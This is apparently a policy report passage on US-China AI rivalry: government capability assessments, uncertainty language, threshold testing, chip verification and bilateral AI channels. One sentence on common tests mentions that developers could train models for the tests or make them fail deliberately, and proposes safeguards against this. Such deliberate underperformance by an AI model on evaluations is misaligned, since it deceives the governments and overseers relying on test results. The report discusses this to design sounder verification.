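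In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against describing AI development as a race, and distinguished the dangers of that description from the dangers of an actual race. Even if nobody is racing yet, the language can make caution look like weakness and make cooperation harder, until both sides start to race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of the Chinese dash for superintelligence that Americans were citing to justify their own.

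Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that Xi Jinping would have called for Chinese-made chips anyway, but that American restrictions may have given him the domestic support to pay for such an expensive programme. He called this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy" and conceded that "we may never know". Anthropic replies that China launched its main industrial policies for chips years before the export controls. Both can be right, because the programme could have existed already and then grown in response to the controls. DARPA's reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation project followed that pattern.

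Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that the US and China have the same goal for AI. Chan (2026) told the House China committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a tool. On a podcast, he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" and said its government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese academic similarly described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to produce immediate economic and social benefits.

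The same academic said that the biggest Chinese companies are pursuing AGI too, so the two governments' goals differ more clearly than those of the leading laboratories. The security problem also remains even if the goals differ. Chan thinks the United States should keep a lead in cyber, and said it would be bad if China had a Mythos-level model first and could test it on American defences. A Chinese company that only wanted to sell better programming software might still build such a model, since the skills for fixing code and breaking into it overlap. Chan's argument is more useful as an objection to measuring the whole competition by a single lag in months, because countries with different goals could each be ahead in the contest they care about most.

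Participants in this debate also disagree about how much the race explains policy. Edelman thinks it is more "baked into" Chinese policy, while in the United States it is mainly a justification that officials add afterwards. On that view, less talk of a race would change American speeches more than policy. Such talk also hasn't clearly increased public support for AI. Edelman observed in June that AI was polling badly and that many communities were resisting data centres, after months of warnings about China. This is weak evidence, because AI might have been even less popular without the warnings. A good test would give comparable groups different descriptions of the competition, then ask their views on the speed and regulation of AI development.

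### Controls that came before the tests

The dates of assessments and policy decisions offer only limited evidence that the assessments drove policy. If they had, decisions should have come after assessments, and different findings should have led to different decisions.

| Date | Decision or proposal | What officials had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips | Some experts put the US three or more years ahead |
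| Summer 2025 | Draft rule against Chinese open models, later stopped | R1, but no CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model |
| April 2026 | White House promises a crackdown on distillation; House investigation begins | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 20 July 2026 | Report of a revived push for a ban | Moonshot's claims; official tests followed on 23 July |
| October 2026 | Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian systems | A year of CAISI evaluations, plus separate claims of spying |
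| 20 November 2026 | House committees' 12 recommendations | Assessments of GLM-5.3, secret briefings and company documents |

The chip controls are the most important American measure on the list. They came before ChatGPT, and more than two and a half years before the Commerce Department created CAISI. The US first restricted China's access to chips when the American lead seemed to be measured in years. In May 2026, when the lead seemed to be measured in months, a memo reaffirmed the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The direction of policy changed much less than the estimate of the lead.

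The Trump administration's campaign against distillation also began before Kimi K3 made it famous. WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) dates from 24 April, nearly three months before that model. The House committees were already concerned about American companies' use of Chinese AI when they opened their investigation in April, before GLM-5.3 existed. GLM-5.3 later gave them a striking conclusion.

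Assessments seem to have had more influence on smaller choices. They helped make cyber the main security concern about Chinese models, because testers reported their most alarming results in that area. They also created demand for more assessments, which was probably useful. Fist used the surprise over R1 to ask for a government testing team, and Budd cited CAISI's first evaluation in his letter on testing capacity. CNAS proposed an official risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and the House committees recommended systematic evaluation.

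Commercial rivalry could account for most of the speed of AI development without any government assessment. Chan described a race among American laboratories to reach AGI first, and said they and other technology companies might together spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and other computing infrastructure in 2027. Edelman guessed that the biggest American technology companies have more free cash to invest than the Chinese state can raise for the same purpose. In China, hundreds of companies are competing for domestic customers. A company that might lose its users to a better model next month has reason to hurry whatever a government assessment concludes. Government assessments matter more for decisions companies can't make themselves, such as who may buy advanced chips and whether a law makes every developer slow down at once.

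## Ways to make assessments less likely to drive a race

A government that stopped assessing its rival's AI would still have to decide on export controls, weapons and safety rules, but it would be relying on rumours and the rival's own claims. The main proposals therefore concern how analysts write assessments, what they measure, who helps them and who sees the results. Most of these ideas are too new to AI for anyone to know whether they slow a race. The evidence for them comes mainly from ordinary intelligence work, arms control and a few episodes in 2026.

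### Changing how analysts work

US intelligence agencies already have rules for stating uncertainty. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might think it likely that a Chinese company has an unreleased model better than its public one, but have low confidence because the only evidence is one informant's word.

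CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and doesn't have to follow that directive. Its error margins cover statistical noise but not the choice of tests, which changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag by six months. A fuller version of "eight months behind" might read:

> On nine tests that the US government chose, DeepSeek's best public model performed about as well in April 2026 as an American model released eight months earlier. Other sets of tests put it two to six months behind. It matched an American model released eleven weeks earlier in mathematics and science, but did clearly worse in hacking, rewriting software and unfamiliar puzzles. Confidence in the overall figure is moderate, because two of the tests are private and one score is partly an estimate. The figure leaves out unreleased models, chips and military use, and is not a forecast of when China will catch up.

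A newspaper could shorten this to "DeepSeek's public model trails by two to eight months, depending on the test".

Readers may quote whichever end of the range suits them, as they already do with separate estimates, but a published range at least lets others see what they left out. A wide range is less useful for planning, so analysts should also say what evidence would narrow it.

Analysts can also test several explanations against the same evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they look mainly for evidence that counts against each explanation. This simplified example applies it to Chinese AI:

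| Evidence | China could keep pace alone | China depends on copying | China hides much stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public lag has stayed at months | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which wasn't public | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
| Chinese executives complain about chip shortages | Counts against | Fits | Counts against |

Politicians quote the short lag more than any other fact, but it fits all three explanations, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The method has a mixed record. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps and may have judged less consistently. The table is probably more useful for exposing weak arguments than for calculating an answer.

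A separate team could study how Chinese leaders see the balance. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls whatever happened, and thought these would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. American officials who meant the talks to reassure China would need to know this. But state media may not reflect what leaders believe, and Team B showed how easily analysts can substitute a theory about a rival's beliefs for evidence about its weapons. The team should therefore describe what Chinese leaders believe and leave estimates of Chinese capabilities to others.

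Scoring old forecasts would show which analysts deserve trust. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If eight of ten events given that chance happen, the analyst's average is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who says "50 percent" every time.

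Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts this way in a 2014 study and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Analysts who are scored may choose easy questions, so someone outside the office should set the questions in advance. A good question would have been "Will Huawei make more than 400,000 AI chips this year?" in 2025, when the Commerce Department's ceiling for Huawei's output seems to have been far too low.

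### Measuring what Chinese systems can do

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, argues that officials should ask what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are. A model that can run a hacking campaign by itself endangers an American hospital whether or not an American model is better. Remler also thinks relative measures make officials complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* similarly said some thresholds would be worrying even if a six-to-nine-month gap held.

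Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release from seven leading Chinese developers. Classified or confidential parts would go to the rest of the government, and to some allies, within 96 hours. The department would announce beforehand which developers and systems it planned to test. Remler suggests a budget of $10 million to $20 million a year, about what ONA used to cost. National laboratories would run secret tests on subjects such as weapons design and write summaries that could be published.

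Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and an assessment three days later could have corrected exaggerated claims about the model before they spread. A week after the release, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model had "rocked the internet" by matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent work. CAISI's results, which put it well below Opus 4.8 on a standard programming test, did not come out until 17 July.

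Speed also makes errors more likely. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first badly underestimated GLM-5.3's hacking ability because of its test settings, and a tester with a 72-hour deadline might have published that first result. A good compromise would be to publish a result marked as preliminary, with a fixed date for the full one. CAISI can sometimes work nearly that fast. It published its V4 evaluation within about ten days of the model's release.

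It is harder to say whether absolute measures calm people or alarm them. They can calm people because a hospital that learns which attacks a model can carry out can prepare for them without anyone in Washington needing to speed up American AI. But unlike a lag, which can grow or shrink, absolute capability almost never falls, so a series of reports on what Chinese models can do will describe one new danger after another. Remler warned that a Chinese system too weak for autonomous hacking in early 2026 could be capable of it by the end of the year, and by July Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack once.

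Remler's plan is also biased towards alarming findings because it would test only Chinese systems. He thinks Western researchers have exaggerated the dangers of American AI, and he presents his assessments as a complement to tighter export controls and investment restrictions. A report that a Chinese model had crossed a threshold would be accurate but misleading if it omitted that three American models had crossed it six months earlier.

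Some evidence suggests that a frightening result, measured in absolute terms, can lead to talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites officials who said that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Although the model was American, both governments could see that attackers might use something like it against them. Testing both countries' models against the same thresholds would make that reaction more likely. Officials could also decide in advance what defensive step each threshold should trigger, so that software repairs begin before anyone demands a faster race.

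### Measuring together

Several governments already compare testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose 11 members include the United States but not China. Shared tests cost little, and a British or Japanese result can reveal an American mistake. Remler complained in June that UK AISI's publications had never mentioned a Chinese model, but a month later UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested one, Kimi K3.

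Remler finds the network too weak because some members hedge between Washington and Beijing. He proposes monthly meetings of a smaller group of allies, which would agree on common tests for Chinese AI and set up a process for joint action against Chinese developers. This arrangement would make the tests harder for Beijing to accept. On 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed a declaration on AI, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Chinese officials would also have good reason to treat the tests as part of the sanctions if the same group tested a company's model and planned sanctions against the company. Governments could reduce that problem by leaving the tests to technical institutes and publishing results for all countries' models.

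The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on what AI can do and what harm it could cause, but it doesn't rank countries. For the first edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel. A second edition appeared in February 2026 without American backing. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI too. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes.

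Such reports are slow, and a yearly review will always miss the latest models, so they are better suited to settling definitions, such as what counts as "autonomous" hacking. It is harder to accuse an American analyst of inventing a threat if Chinese experts helped write the definition the analyst uses.

The United States and China could agree on common tests. Each government might run the same tasks on its own companies' models and tell the other whether a model had passed a threshold, but not its full score. Developers could train their models for the tests or make them fail deliberately, so a third country might choose the tasks at random from a large pool and watch the runs. Cyber would be a poor place to start because a good hacking test contains information useful to hackers.

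Tests of whether models refuse to help amateurs make biological weapons would reveal less about national strength than capability assessments do. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, says neither the US nor China benefits if small groups gain abilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. Its deputy director, Xiao (2026), argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The two governments are still far from common tests.

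### Counting chips and data centres

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to check that both sides were complying. The usual precedent is the first strategic arms agreement of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles with their own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. This worked because missile silos are large, don't move and take a long time to build. Negotiators limited launchers partly because each side could count the other's in satellite images. The warheads inside couldn't be counted this way, and both sides went on to build many more of them.

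Large data centres are also easy to see. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, a site with 100,000 advanced chips draws 150 megawatts and needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips draws 1.5 megawatts and wouldn't stand out in an industrial district. Photographs of even a large site don't show which chips are inside, or whether they are training a new model or running a chatbot.

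The number of chips isn't known well enough either. The difference between the low and high ends of Zakaria's estimate of China's smuggled chips would fill eleven sites with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s each. Counting chips would also have missed much of what changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because Z.ai improved the same base model with further training.

Engineers have proposed building some of the checks into the chips. In one design, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but it can't show who is renting it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious method, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors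 would repeat small parts of the training to check that the developer's records were true.

Chips for such inspections would have to resist tampering, and inspectors would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Trust is a problem even for simple location checks. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had them. China's own chips also wouldn't contain American checks.

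Supporters can fairly reply that verification doesn't have to catch everything. Paul Nitze, the Team B adviser who later negotiated arms agreements, thought verification was good enough if it detected a militarily significant violation in time to respond. That standard is realistic for a secret site with a million chips, but it becomes harder to meet as developers learn to get more from fewer chips, because smaller violations become significant.

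### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Direct contact is the easiest of these proposals to carry out, and in 2026 the two governments began to try it. They had held an official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, the Biden White House said both presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Earlier in 2026, both countries declined to join a wider declaration on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

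Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place that September as part of the two countries' trade talks. After Xi visited Washington later that month, each government published its own list of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the AI passages side by side, and they nearly match. They establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text puts the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese text "in November".

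Neither passage defines an incident or specifies who would answer a call. The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they evidently had none yet.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The claim rests on his spoken account alone. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a future "action plan" for the relationship as a whole.

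Bessent left the scope of the understanding unclear, speaking first of "any military decisions" and later of a "major military operation". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two countries also continued to compete. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the meeting, and at the summit Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

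The incident channel could still keep governments from mistaking the misuse of another country's AI model for deliberate escalation, a danger Tsinghua CISS warns about. If an American power company found that an intruder had used a Chinese open-weight model, an official expecting a Chinese attack might take this as evidence of Beijing's involvement, even though anyone can download the model. With a working channel, Washington could ask about the intrusion and Beijing could help trace it. Beijing could also lie, so analysts would have to check its answer against other evidence.

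Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the best case against expecting much from a channel between Washington and Beijing. Leaders can approve one, but without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, they get "a channel rather than a process". A phone line is also useless if nobody answers, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, answer that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular exchanges about small incidents would build that habit and give both sides practice in using the line.

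### Secrets, bluffs and hidden strength

Greater openness can harm security. A precise figure for the chips in one Chinese data centre could alert Beijing to an informant there, and a published list of American weaknesses is useful to an attacker. These risks are a good reason to withhold particular facts, but not most test results for public models, because anyone can download those models and repeat the tests. Agencies can also publish a conclusion and its range without the secret evidence, although readers then have to take more on trust.

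A rival can also mislead the testers. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force because it was weak. A Chinese company looking for customers also has reason to exaggerate, but a government that fears new export controls may prefer to look weaker than it is. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says that China operates models outsiders can't see. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release.

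If Beijing chose that option, the published lag would grow even if Chinese AI kept improving at the same speed. If every strong Chinese release led to an alarming assessment and then a new American restriction, Chinese companies would have another reason to keep their best models private. Analysts can reduce the risk of missing hidden strength by watching chip purchases, hiring and what Chinese customers are using. They should also report the ability of public models separately from their estimate of secret ones, so that a change in release policy doesn't look like a change in ability.

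### When to keep an assessment secret

In formal models, telling close rivals exactly where they stand can raise the risk. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when two hostile countries are nearly level, both believe a decisive advantage is near, and the assessment would do little to help outsiders protect themselves. An estimate that an American laboratory is three weeks ahead of a Chinese one in automating AI research might meet these conditions, and publishing it could lead both to drop safety tests. But if the same laboratory found that an open-weight model could break into hospital networks, hospitals would need to know quickly.

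Secrecy also makes sense for instructions that would help someone build a dangerous system, and for weaknesses in a country's own defences until it has repaired them. It works badly if the rival already has the information, because then it only keeps the public and outside experts from knowing it. Before 1961, secrecy about spy flights made it harder for Eisenhower to answer politicians who believed in the missile gap.

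A secret assessment needs critics who have security clearance and work outside the office that wrote it, and a date for reconsidering whether to release it. The government should set the rules on what to publish before it has the results. Otherwise officials can publish the findings that help their case and classify the rest. In August, Representative Khanna cited press reports that alleged this about CAISI.
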